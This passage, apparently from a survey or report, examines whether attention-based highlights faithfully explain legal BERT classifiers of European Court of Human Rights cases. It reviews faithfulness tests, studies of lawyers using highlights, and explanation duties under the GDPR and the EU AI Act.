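Paragraph weights are most useful for deciding where to look. Among 43 paragraphs of facts, a lawyer can start with the two or three that the model weighted most and judge whether they support the predicted article. A paragraph is easier to assess than scattered coloured tokens because it contains a complete statement. The lawyer should also check which paragraphs the model processed, since hierarchical models also have length limits. aLEXa used at most 48 paragraphs of 224 tokens, and the selection model used 50 paragraphs of 256. Text beyond these limits gets no weight, even if it is important.

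BERT compresses each paragraph of up to 256 tokens into one vector, and the attention weight applies to the whole vector, so it does not show what the model used within the paragraph. Chalkidis and colleagues found that their selection model treated references to health problems and medical examinations as support for Article 3, even when there was no concrete evidence of ill-treatment. A highlighted paragraph about a medical examination might therefore describe injuries from a beating or a routine visit to a doctor. The highlighting would look convincing in the first case, although the model might have relied on the same words in both.

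Place names raise a similar problem. In the 2019 visualisation of the police beating case, the coloured words include "concussion" and "bruises", but also "Kharkiv" and the names of its police station and prosecutor's office. Without the word colours, a reader would see only a heavily weighted paragraph about police violence, with no reason to suspect that the city mattered. When Chalkidis and colleagues replaced names with general tags such as "LOCATION" and retrained HIER-BERT, its F1 fell from 82.0 to 80.1. This small drop suggests that the model had relied on names to some extent.

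A lawyer or analyst can run the same test on a single case by replacing "Kharkiv" with another city and running the classifier again. They should compare the predicted probabilities as well as the paragraph weights, because a paragraph's weight can stay almost the same while its contribution to the score changes considerably.

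## Tests on legal classifiers against the model's behaviour and lawyers' reasons

Replacing "Kharkiv" with another city tests one suspicion about one case. Researchers test an explanation method more generally by altering the text of hundreds of cases and measuring how the classifier responds. Namazov and colleagues did this on ECtHR cases for several methods, including attention weights. For some of the methods, they also asked legal experts whether the highlighted passages were good reasons.

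### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Both tests need a rationale, so the analyst first turns the token scores into passages, for instance by taking the highest-scoring ones. The classifier then processes the case twice more, once with only the rationale and once with everything else. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the standard formulas, which come from DeYoung and colleagues:

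sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale only)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the label it predicted for the full text. A good rationale has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score.

Suppose a classifier gives a violation a probability of 0.90 from the full text, 0.80 from the rationale alone and 0.70 from the rest of the text. Sufficiency is 0.10 and comprehensiveness is 0.20. Whether these are good scores depends on how far the probability can fall. If a blank text gets 0.50, the most that removing text would normally take away is 0.40. Namazov and colleagues therefore divide by this amount, and they reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better for both scores:

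normalised sufficiency = (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 0.75

normalised comprehensiveness = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50

The rationale alone preserves 75% of the confidence that the text adds, and removing the rationale takes away 50%. The normalised scores become unstable when a blank text gets almost the same probability as the full text. If the blank text got a probability of 0.89, the divisor would be 0.01, and a change of 0.005 in the probability would move a score by 0.5.

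### Removing text and retraining

In both tests, the probability may fall simply because the altered text is unlike the training data, a weakness that Bastings and Filippova pointed out. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) to address this. The analyst scores the parts of every training and test example and replaces the highest-scoring share with uninformative filler. The analyst then trains a new model on the altered training examples and measures its accuracy on the altered test examples. Lower accuracy means the scores were better at finding important parts.

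Hooker and colleagues showed how much retraining matters in tests on image classifiers. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new model trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the original fall therefore came from giving the classifier inputs unlike its training data rather than from the lost information.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR measures the accuracy of a new model, not the one the analyst wants to explain. Like other removal tests, ROAR can also understate the importance of repeated information.

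Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed areas. Blurring the importance maps improved their scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the model. Shape matters even when the removed areas are chosen at random. With half of each bird photograph missing, a retrained model was 71% accurate if the missing pixels were scattered and 28% accurate if they formed one rectangle. Text probably behaves similarly, since a reader can often guess scattered missing words but not a missing paragraph. The fairest control for a highlighted passage is therefore a random passage of the same length.

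### Attention weights on a corrected ECtHR dataset

Namazov and colleagues first had to correct the data. The 2019 ECtHR dataset labels 3,549 training cases as non-violations, but the Court had examined the complaint and found no violation in only 652 of them. Most of the others were inadmissible. In some, the Court had found a violation but worded its conclusion in a way that the labelling software did not detect.

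They built a new dataset from the Court's public database, with 15,221 violation cases and 1,573 non-violation cases, and used 1,573 of each for their experiments. Their classifier, a hierarchical version of LEGAL-BERT, had an F1 score of 0.77 overall, 0.83 for cases under Article 8 (private and family life) and 0.76 for those under Article 6 (fair trial).

They compared attention with several other scoring methods and with two methods that select whole passages. MaRC, one of the passage-selection methods, gives each token a value between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the token the classifier receives. It adjusts these values until the classifier assigns the predicted label a high probability from the selected text and a low one from the remaining text. Penalties keep the selection short and favour unbroken passages.

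The other method, ISR, scores the tokens of each case in seven ways, including by attention weight and at random, and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most. On average, MaRC selected about 520 tokens per case and ISR about 570, each roughly an eighth of the text.

The table gives the main results. Its last two columns show the classifier's F1 score on the rationale alone (higher is better) and on the rest of the text (lower is better).

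| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1, rationale only | F1, rationale removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
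| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Attention weights did about as well as random scores on normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A comprehensiveness of 0.42 might have looked good without the random baseline, which the deletion test on AoS lacked. Integrated gradients did no better than attention, so the poor result is not specific to attention. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient helped somewhat.

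MaRC has a large lead, but it searches for the passages that do best on almost exactly these two tests. Its scores show that such passages exist, but are weaker evidence that the classifier relies on them when given the whole case. ISR's selection rule resembles only the comprehensiveness test, which probably explains why it scored well on that test and close to random on sufficiency.

Attention does much better in the F1 columns. With only the passages that attention selected, the classifier scored 0.73, the best result of any method and close to its 0.77 on the full text. Without those passages, it scored 0.44, the same as MaRC and close to LIME's 0.41. The test set has only 334 cases, so a gap of 0.03 means little, but the gap between 0.73 and the 0.51 for random passages is too large to dismiss.

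Attention also did best under ROAR, which Namazov and colleagues used to compare the methods at equal lengths. MaRC and ISR did only moderately well, with ISR ahead of MaRC, the reverse of their order in the first two columns of the table. With integrated gradients, performance fell steeply and then jumped as more text was removed. Losing more information should not help a classifier, so the jump suggests that chance differences between training runs affected the results. The positions of the removed tokens may also have revealed the label.

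Together, the results suggest that tokens with large attention weights contain a lot of information about the outcome. Wiegreffe and Pinter found a similar result when they imposed a recurrent network's attention weights on a simpler network. It is less clear whether this classifier's confidence depended on those tokens.

### How the tests can disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the normalised scores measure the classifier's confidence, while F1 depends only on its labels. Suppose a classifier gives its predicted label a probability of 0.90 in each of ten cases. With only the passages from method A, the probability stays at 0.90 in seven cases and falls to 0.20 in the other three, so the average is 0.69 and three labels change. With only the passages from method B, it falls to 0.55 in all ten, so the average is lower but no label changes. Method A therefore has the better sufficiency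 score, but method B has the better F1. Something like this may have happened with MaRC and attention.

F1 also depends on the correct label, whereas sufficiency depends only on the model's own prediction. If the model predicts wrongly from the full text but correctly from the rationale alone, F1 rises even though the rationale did not reproduce the model's original prediction. Namazov and colleagues therefore consider F1 inadequate for evaluating rationales. This is a good reason not to treat the 0.73 as a faithfulness score, but a method that keeps so many labels correct has clearly found informative text.

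Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also conflict. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with an artificial model that has four input features. In the table, the features are passages of a text, and the model gives the predicted label a probability of 1.00 when it reads the full text.

| Passages in the rationale | Probability with only these passages | Probability without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
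| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Passages 2 and 3 are the best pair on sufficiency because keeping only them preserves the highest probability. Passages 3 and 4 are the best pair on comprehensiveness because removing them lowers the probability most. Passages 1 and 2 are the worst pair on both tests, yet they have the largest individual effects. Removing passage 1 alone lowers the probability by 0.60, and removing passage 2 alone lowers it by 0.15. A third test, infidelity, compares each feature's score with effects like these, so it favours an explanation that ranks passages 1 and 2 highest.

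All three tests measure the model's behaviour correctly. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because the general requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. Highlighting a passage could mean that the prediction depends on it or that the passage is enough to produce the prediction, and an analyst has to decide which claim to test. Comprehensiveness is more relevant to a lawyer who hopes to overturn a prediction by disputing one fact, because the lawyer needs to know whether the prediction would change without that fact. Sufficiency matters more to someone who wants to read three paragraphs instead of 43.

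This argument is especially relevant to attention displays, because an attention weight corresponds to neither claim. Anyone who offers a display as an explanation should first state what the reader may conclude from it and then choose the test. ROAR falls outside Shanklin and colleagues' framework because it changes the model as well as the input.

### What legal experts thought of the passages

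For the expert review, Namazov and colleagues chose ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five under Article 6 and five under Article 8. One legal expert, who knew the article and the outcome, read the facts of each case and marked the passages that supported a violation. A second expert saw only these passages and those from MaRC and ISR, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one.

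ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. The reviewer did not assess passages selected by raw attention alone, so the study contains no expert assessment of attention. ISR may have used attention weights in some cases, but it may also have used LIME or even random scores.

Many of the passages MaRC selected were incomprehensible. They included "stated that, based", dates without events, and sentences that broke off just before the important fact. The human expert had mostly chosen whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, which preserved the order of events. MaRC's selection conveyed less than the expert's, although it was longer, with 168 passages and 5,183 tokens compared with the expert's 91 passages and 3,959 tokens.

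A heat-map would leave the surrounding words visible, so its readers would have an easier task than the reviewer did. However, context may not help much. In an earlier round with five other cases, experts could consult the case text while judging single passages, although they had to take the highlighted words largely at face value. They found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome.

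Expert reviews are expensive, so Namazov and colleagues also tried three language models as reviewers. Llama 3.1 agreed most with the human reviewer's judgements of sufficiency, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, so this estimate is very uncertain. All three models are more than two years old, and current ones may well do better.

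### Wrong about the model, or right about a bad model

When a lawyer rejects a highlighted passage, the fault may lie in the explanation or in the classifier. The explanation may be wrong about which text the model relied on, in which case a better explanation method is needed. Alternatively, the explanation may be accurate, and the model may rely on something that is not a good legal reason. Fixing that requires a better classifier, because a better explanation would only make the problem easier to see.

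ISR's 25 passages from *Malayevy v. Russia*, a case about the sale of a flat and an eviction, show how difficult it can be to distinguish what a classifier used from what the explanation method favoured. All of them contain a full stop, and 14 contain a paragraph number, as in "in moscow . 9 . on 10", although the reviewer described them as random words. The classifier may have used the paragraph numbers. Alternatively, ISR's scoring method may have favoured full stops, which Clark and colleagues found often receive large attention weights, and included the numbers only because they are next to full stops. Running the classifier again on the test cases without paragraph numbers would help to settle this.

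Santosh and colleagues ran this test on a classifier for the 2019 dataset and found that it depended on paragraph numbers. In admissible cases, the facts follow a section on procedure, so their paragraph numbers start higher than in inadmissible cases, which the dataset labels as non-violations. Deleting the numbers from the test cases lowered F1 from 81.2 to 51.2. The word "represented" is part of the formula that opens inadmissible cases, and adding it to the facts of a case with a violation flipped the predicted label.

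An explanation that highlighted the paragraph numbers would have been faithful to that classifier, but any lawyer would have rejected it, and the rejection would have exposed a serious fault in the classifier. Namazov and colleagues' dataset excludes inadmissible cases, so paragraph numbers should be less informative there. This makes it somewhat more likely that ISR's passages are unfaithful to the model.

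The same experiment shows how ROAR can give misleading results. When Santosh and colleagues also deleted the paragraph numbers from the training cases, the new classifier scored 82.7, slightly better than the original. Under ROAR, the numbers would therefore have seemed unimportant, even though the original classifier performed very badly without them. Some of that fall may have come from unfamiliar input, but deleting a few digits changes a text much less than deleting most of its words. When the change to the text is small, a test without retraining can be a better way to explain an existing model.

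Santosh and colleagues then tried to make the classifier ignore such clues. A legal expert sorted predictive words into relevant and irrelevant ones, and the training penalised the model if its internal vectors revealed the irrelevant words, the country or the length of the case. The researchers scored paragraphs with integrated gradients and compared the top ones with those an expert had marked. The share that matched rose from 29.7% to 34.5%, compared with 28.2% for a random selection. The classifier relied less on such clues while F1 stayed at about 81.5, but most of its top paragraphs still differed from the expert's.

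### Agreement with the Court and between experts

Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, used the Court's reasoning as the standard. Their LEGAL-BERT model predicts whether each article was violated, claimed without success or not claimed. They scored the paragraphs of each case with integrated gradients and with a contrastive method meant to find paragraphs that favour the predicted label over a particular alternative.

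They then correlated these scores with whether the Court had cited the paragraph in its ruling. The absolute correlations ranged from 0.003 to 0.094, and random scores reached 0.045, so there was almost no agreement. Some highlighted paragraphs were relevant to the case but supported a different outcome from the one the model predicted.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues did not check whether the predictions depended on the highlighted paragraphs, so these correlations cannot show which of the two failures occurred. The model was poor at recognising unsuccessful claims, with an F1 of 17.0 out of 100, so it may not have learned any good reasons for that label. Staliūnaitė and colleagues did not test attention weights.

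In another experiment, which examines the model more directly, they removed information about legal concepts, such as particular types of legal argument, from the vectors that the classifier uses. They conclude that this had no significant effect on its predictions, which would suggest that the model does not need these concepts. However, F1 fell by as much as 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would matter if the fall were real. Only a few hundred cases had the necessary annotations, so the experiment may have been too small to detect real effects.

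Comparisons with human reasons also assume that lawyers agree on what those reasons are. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, tested this by asking two experts in human rights law to highlight the text that supported their own predictions in 40 cases. The experts did this separately for each article, which gave 76 case-article pairs. Their agreement had an average kappa of only 0.24, ranging from −0.03 to 0.56.

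Much of the disagreement seems to have come from unclear questions. Article 6 covers several rights, and the experts did not know which the applicant had invoked. Their average kappa was 0.15 for Article 6 and 0.26 for the other articles. It was lowest, at 0.09, for secondary complaints that the Court's database does not list. Agreement was also lower in cases with more paragraphs.

Xu and colleagues compared the experts' highlights with integrated-gradient scores from six BERT classifiers. The average kappa was between 0.09 and 0.12, which is poor, but much closer to the 0.24 that the experts achieved with each other than to a perfect score of 1. Giving the classifiers the text of the article as well as the facts improved their predictions but hardly changed their agreement with the experts, so Xu and colleagues suggest that the models "might be right for the wrong reasons". That is plausible,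 but it again depends on integrated gradients having identified those reasons correctly.

Even two experts who highlight the same sentence may have different reasons. The low agreement is also a reason for caution about the review by Namazov and colleagues, which depended on one person's judgement. Another lawyer might have accepted a few more of MaRC's passages, but would have been less likely to accept "stated that, based".

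### Models with the same accuracy but different explanations

Faithfulness results for one classifier may not apply to another version of it. El Kacemi and colleagues fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT on ECtHR cases with and without an extra training term meant to reduce stereotyping. The term pushed apart the vectors of words with opposite meanings related to warmth and competence, two qualities people commonly use to stereotype groups. They repeated the training five times with different random starting values.

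The term had little effect on accuracy or fairness. The average F1 was 0.670 without it and 0.656 with it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The gap in predictions between cases that mentioned certain gender-related words and cases that did not was 0.149 without the term and 0.156 with it. For ethnicity-related words, the gap was 0.119 without the term and 0.117 with it.

Sufficiency, however, worsened in every run. The table shows the average change in probability when the classifier received only the highest-scoring tokens, with placeholders replacing the rest. Lower figures are better.

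| Tokens kept | SHAP, original training | SHAP, extra term | Integrated gradients, original training | Integrated gradients, extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.168 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 | 0.126 | 0.195 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 | 0.124 | 0.257 |

Comprehensiveness hardly changed. Pairing the words at random had much the same effect on sufficiency, so the effect came from pushing the vectors apart, not from anything specific to stereotypes. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that explanation tests cannot replace fairness tests. Their results also mean that an analyst who retrains a legal classifier should repeat the faithfulness tests, even if its accuracy has not changed. They did not test attention weights, but there is no obvious reason why attention would be unaffected.

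It is less certain that the explanations themselves became worse. With the original training, keeping ten times as many tokens changed the SHAP score by only 0.001, so the selected tokens seem to have contributed very little. The score may mostly reflect how the classifier responds to a text made up almost entirely of placeholders, and the extra training term could have changed that response. Subtracting the effect of a blank text, as Namazov and colleagues did, and adding a row of results for randomly chosen tokens would show how much of the difference comes from the explanations.

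## What attention highlights do for legal readers and for legal duties to explain

Highlights that do poorly on a faithfulness test may still help a lawyer, for example by making a relevant paragraph easier to find. In studies that gave people legal texts with attention highlights, the highlights generally saved time when readers had to find or check information, but made no demonstrable difference when readers had to make decisions. None of these studies used a BERT classifier, so they are only indirect evidence about legal BERT models.

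### Deciding cases

Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, trained an attention network, a design older than BERT, to predict legal decisions and used its attention weights to highlight the case text. In an evaluation with 61 people, the highlights did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of participants' decisions. A study this small could have missed a modest benefit, but it does not support using highlights to help people decide faster or more accurately.

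The paper's legal material covers disputes over internet domain names at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). To win, a complainant must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no right or legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. If a highlight falls on a sentence about the holder offering to sell the name to the complainant, the reader finds the sentence sooner but still has to judge whether the offer shows bad faith.

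### Checking a summary

*Towards Explainable AI* (Norkute, Herger and colleagues, 2021) studied editors at Thomson Reuters, a legal information company. A model drafts a short summary of the allegations in a new court case, and an editor with legal training checks it against a document of 10 to 100 pages.

The model is a pointer-generator network, which writes a summary one word at a time. For each word, it computes attention weights over the source text. It can then choose a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the source, using the weights as copying probabilities. To colour the document, Norkute and colleagues averaged the weights over all the words of the summary, smoothed them over five neighbouring words, and rescaled them so that the scores in each document ran from 0 to 1.

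Dark colours therefore often mark text that the summary repeats, which is what an editor checking the summary needs to find. The attention weights in a BERT classifier have no such direct link to its output.

Two editors took part, each with more than ten years' experience of the editorial system. In the first round, each reviewed 11 cases with attention highlights and 11 without. Three weeks later, they did the same with overlap highlights, which mark the source sentences whose wording best matches the summary, without using the model's weights. The table gives the median time per case in seconds.

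| | Round 1: attention highlights | Round 1: no highlights | Round 2: overlap highlights | Round 2: no highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First editor | 73.3 | 131.7 | 117.0 | 72.2 |
| Second editor | 83.5 | 170.7 | 129.5 | 128.0 |
| Both editors | 82.9 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 119.5 |

Both editors were much faster with attention highlights than without them in the same round. But the first editor's median time without highlights fell from 131.7 to 72.2 seconds between rounds, which is about as large as the apparent effect of the highlights. Practice or easier cases may explain the drop. The study is encouraging, but two editors are too few for a reliable estimate of the time saved. Norkute and colleagues call it a rapid pilot and did not measure the quality of the edited summaries.

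### Finding answers in a complaint

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) used the same model in a larger experiment with 206 students from nine US law schools. Each student read three complaints (the documents that open a civil lawsuit), answered questions about the facts and allegations in them, and rated whether each plaintiff should win. Nielsen and colleagues randomly assigned the students to work with highlights, a one-sentence summary, both or neither.

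Students with highlights alone took an average of 941 seconds, about 30% less than the 1,338 seconds for students with no help. The summary alone saved no time. Students with both seemed slower than those with highlights alone, but the statistical evidence for this is weak. Average accuracy was between 85.4% and 87.7% in all four groups, and neither kind of help changed how students rated the plaintiffs' cases.

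The researchers' test of whether the groups were equally accurate could rule out differences of about 7 percentage points, but it could have missed a loss of two or three. They also used only complaints whose model-generated summaries two attorneys had judged ready to publish, a standard that 58 of 100 sample complaints met. The experiment therefore cannot show how highlights affect readers when the model gets a document wrong.

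*Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023) had already used data from the same students to study how they read. Every second, the software recorded which lines were on the screen. Students with a summary and highlights divided their time between the parts of each complaint much as students with only a summary did. In one of the three complaints, highlights seemed to make the reading order more uniform.

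Nielsen and colleagues take this as a sign that highlights need not lead lawyers to abandon their own judgement. That is reasonable, but a screen shows many lines at once, so the recordings would have looked the same if students had read the dark sentences and skipped the pale ones beside them. The researchers also set each word's shade to the square root of its attention score, which made pale text more noticeable. A score of 0.04, for example, gave a shade of 0.2.

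### Why the results differ

The most likely reason for the mixed results is that finding text differs from judging a prediction. A student looking for a company's address knows when they have found it, so a misleading highlight wastes only a few seconds. Someone deciding whether a domain-name holder acted in bad faith cannot find the answer in any single passage and has to weigh the evidence, including evidence the model may have ignored.

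The studies also used different readers, documents and models, so the task may not be the only reason. A better test would give the same highlights to people doing both tasks.

If the explanation is right, paragraph highlights could help a lawyer find the medical evidence in a long ECtHR case without helping them judge whether the classifier's prediction is correct. That would still be useful, but the highlights should be labelled something like "passages to read first" instead of "reasons for the prediction".

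### Saved time and trust are not evidence of faithfulness

In the 2024 experiment, the students who saved the most time saw highlights but not the summary. The attention weights came from the process of writing the summary, so the highlights were supposed to show what had influenced it. Since these students never saw the summary, the highlights cannot have helped them by explaining it.

Nielsen and colleagues looked for other reasons for the time saving. Students with highlights did no better on questions whose answers were highlighted, and the pattern of wrong answers was the same with and without highlights. The researchers also found no sign that highlights made students overconfident, although only about a third of the students answered the question about confidence. The reason for the saving remains unclear.

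Highlights made by a person might have saved readers as much time, even though they would not reflect the model. A study could test this by highlighting equally relevant text without using the model's weights. If readers were just as fast, the time saving would come from the choice of text and not from insight into the model. Norkute and colleagues' overlap highlights were only a partial control because, besides coming from a different source, they had only one shade and usually covered less of the document than the attention highlights.

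Norkute and colleagues suggest that attention highlights worked better partly because they represented the model's decision-making more closely. They did not test this by changing the source text and checking whether the summary changed. The editors gave another reason, that the highlights resembled how they scan a case for key details. That resemblance makes the highlights plausible but does not show that they are faithful to the model's decision-making.

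Trust is an even weaker measure. The blue shading throughout the text gave the editors the impression that the system had looked at the whole case, and one said, "even if it got it wrong made me trust it more". But the model used only the first 4,800 tokens of each document, and the researchers set the scores for all later text to zero, so this impression was false for any longer case.

One editor also felt confident that a case involved no injuries because the light blue highlights would have marked any. But the model processed only the first 4,800 tokens, so an injury described later would have had no highlight, however serious it was. Legal BERT models with length limits carry the same risk if the display doesn't distinguish low-weight text from text the model never processed.

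The highlights did help an editor notice and correct one error, a summary that described an insurance case as a car accident. This worked because the editor could compare the summary with the document. A prediction that the ECtHR will find a violation is harder to check, because the facts of the case do not include the Court's decision.

### Causes of a prediction and reasons for a decision

A causal explanation of a model's output identifies what made the model produce it, while a legal justification gives the rules and facts that make a decision right. Santosh and colleagues found that adding the word "represented" to a case flipped their classifier's prediction. "The model predicted no violation because of this word" would be an accurate causal explanation, but no judge could use it as a reason in a judgment. A judge could also write sound reasons for the same outcome even if those reasons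 had no influence on the model.

Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, argues that showing the steps of a computation helps litigants and adjudicators only if those steps involve legally meaningful concepts or the facts of the case. Numbers such as a network's connection weights may help engineers verify a system but are unlikely to mean much to its users. Adjudicators must also justify each decision, whether or not software helped them.

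Branting also warns that explanation methods such as LIME could cause due-process problems by misleading users about the real basis of a prediction. On this view, an explanation needs both legal content and accuracy, and an attention display guarantees neither. It may highlight words with legal meaning, but it contains no rule or statement of how the facts satisfy one.

Branting proposes a two-stage model. For domain-name disputes, the first stage predicts 46 factual features from the text, such as whether the domain name contains the entire trademark, and the second uses them to predict the outcome. A complainant with a weak case could then learn that the model found no fact showing that the name was confusingly similar to the trademark, and could add such a fact if one existed.

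The first stage still relies on statistical classifiers and can make mistakes. However, anyone can check whether a domain name contains a trademark much more easily than whether an attention weight of 0.3 influenced a prediction. People must also identify useful features for each area of law and annotate examples, so the approach takes more work than displaying weights a model has already computed.

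Nielsen and colleagues are more optimistic about highlights and think developers of legal AI should prioritise them. Their position is compatible with Branting's because they measured how efficiently people read, while Branting is concerned with explanations that litigants can act on and adjudicators can use to justify a decision.

### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(1) defines these decisions, and Article 15(1)(h) lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in them.

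A research classifier does not fall under this rule merely because its subject is law. LamBERTa makes no decision about anyone when it matches a general question to an article of the Civil Code, and neither does a model that predicts the outcomes of old ECtHR cases for a study. The rule is much more likely to apply to a public body that lets a classifier refuse applications for legal aid without human involvement.

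The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) sets out what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. Its information suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment had treated her as not creditworthy.

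Legal scholars had disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, since the phrase appears only in a non-binding recital. The Court of Justice held that it does. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and easily understood form, mainly so that the person can express a view on the decision and contest it.

The phrase "actually applied" matters most for attention displays, because a heat-map that looks sensible but does not reflect how the classifier reached its result would not meet this standard. The judgment doesn't mention sufficiency, comprehensiveness or any other technical test, so a company could choose how to support its explanation. But attention weights have performed poorly in faithfulness tests, so it should not rely on them without testing them on the classifier it is explaining.

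The Court of Justice also held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, so disclosing every attention weight would not be enough. A heat-map is short, and the GDPR's recitals encourage visualisation where appropriate, but it can mislead a reader who takes dark colours to mean "evidence for" the result.

The person must also be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. An attention display could help them find that data in a long text, but a low weight in one layer does not prove that the model ignored a word. A plain statement of which parts of the file the model processed would be more reliable.

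For credit profiling, the judgment suggests that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. An attention weight doesn't show this, so the analyst has to change the data and run the model again. In the legal-aid example, a useful explanation might be that the system would have accepted the application if the stated monthly income had been €200 lower. The applicant could then check the income figure and contest it if it was wrong.

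A company cannot avoid the duty to explain simply by calling the details of its model a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This could matter for attention displays, because a person who receives only a heat-map cannot check whether it is faithful, but an authority or court with access to the model could commission removal tests.

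A judge who treats a prediction as one consideration among several normally still makes the decision personally, so Article 15(1)(h) would not apply. But the human involvement has to be real. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it.

### Which AI Act duties apply now

The EU's AI Act also covers some systems that only assist a human decision-maker. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. The list also includes similar uses in alternative dispute resolution.

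Several legal classifiers fall outside the high-risk category. The Act excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research. A law firm's tool for predicting its clients' chances is not a tool for judicial authorities, and even court software can fall outside the category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task without significant risk. But a BERT model that a court used to suggest which article of a code applies to a dispute would probably be high-risk.

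*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and changed when parts of it apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III start on 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas says in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main duties for these systems.

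| Provision | Duty | Start date for high-risk court software |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The provider must make the output interpretable for the court and supply instructions | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(11) | The court must tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
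| Article 50 | Providers must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, among other disclosure duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | The court must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to certain affected people | Unclear before 2 December 2027 |

The delay covers only part of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on its face Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is in the delayed part. This probably means that nobody can rely on Article 86 against a court before December 2027, though the opposite reading is also arguable.

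Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real", because they mainly delay the rules. The delay at least gives developers of court software time to test their explanation methods, though they have little official technical guidance so far. By October 2026, the European Parliament's timeline listed only one published harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

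### What an attention display could contribute under the AI Act

A provider could supply an attention display as one of its tools under Article 13. The instructions would need to state which heads and layers the display uses, what the colours mean, how it performed in removal tests and which parts of a long document the model does not process. The editors in Norkute and colleagues' study might have trusted the system less if they had known about the 4,800-token limit. Without this information, a display could make the output harder to interpret correctly, because users would probably overestimate what the colours show.

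Article 14 requires that the judge or official overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Highlights could make oversight faster by directing the judge to passages worth checking. The students' unchanged ratings in the 2024 experiment are mildly reassuring, but the system did not predict who should win, so the experiment did not test whether students would follow a wrong prediction. The case of the editor who trusted the system more even when it was wrong suggests that highlights could make automation bias worse.

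A court or provider can meet the duties in Article 26(11) and Article 50 with a clear notice. Attention weights do not help meet these duties, and a heat-map cannot replace the notice.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further than Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a judge uses a classifier's suggestion when deciding an inheritance dispute, the explanation of the system's role would have to cover what the classifier suggested and how the judge used it. Even a faithful attention display would cover only the model's part in the procedure, not what the judge did.

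The main elements of the decision would be the judge's findings of fact and application of the law. Courts already have to give these reasons under the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, regardless of when the AI Act's duties begin. If the judge applies Article 456 of the Italian Civil Code, the judgment must state where the deceased last lived and why that place determines where the succession opens. A dark highlight on "domicilio" may help the judge find the relevant sentence in the file, but the judge still has to establish the fact and write the reason.
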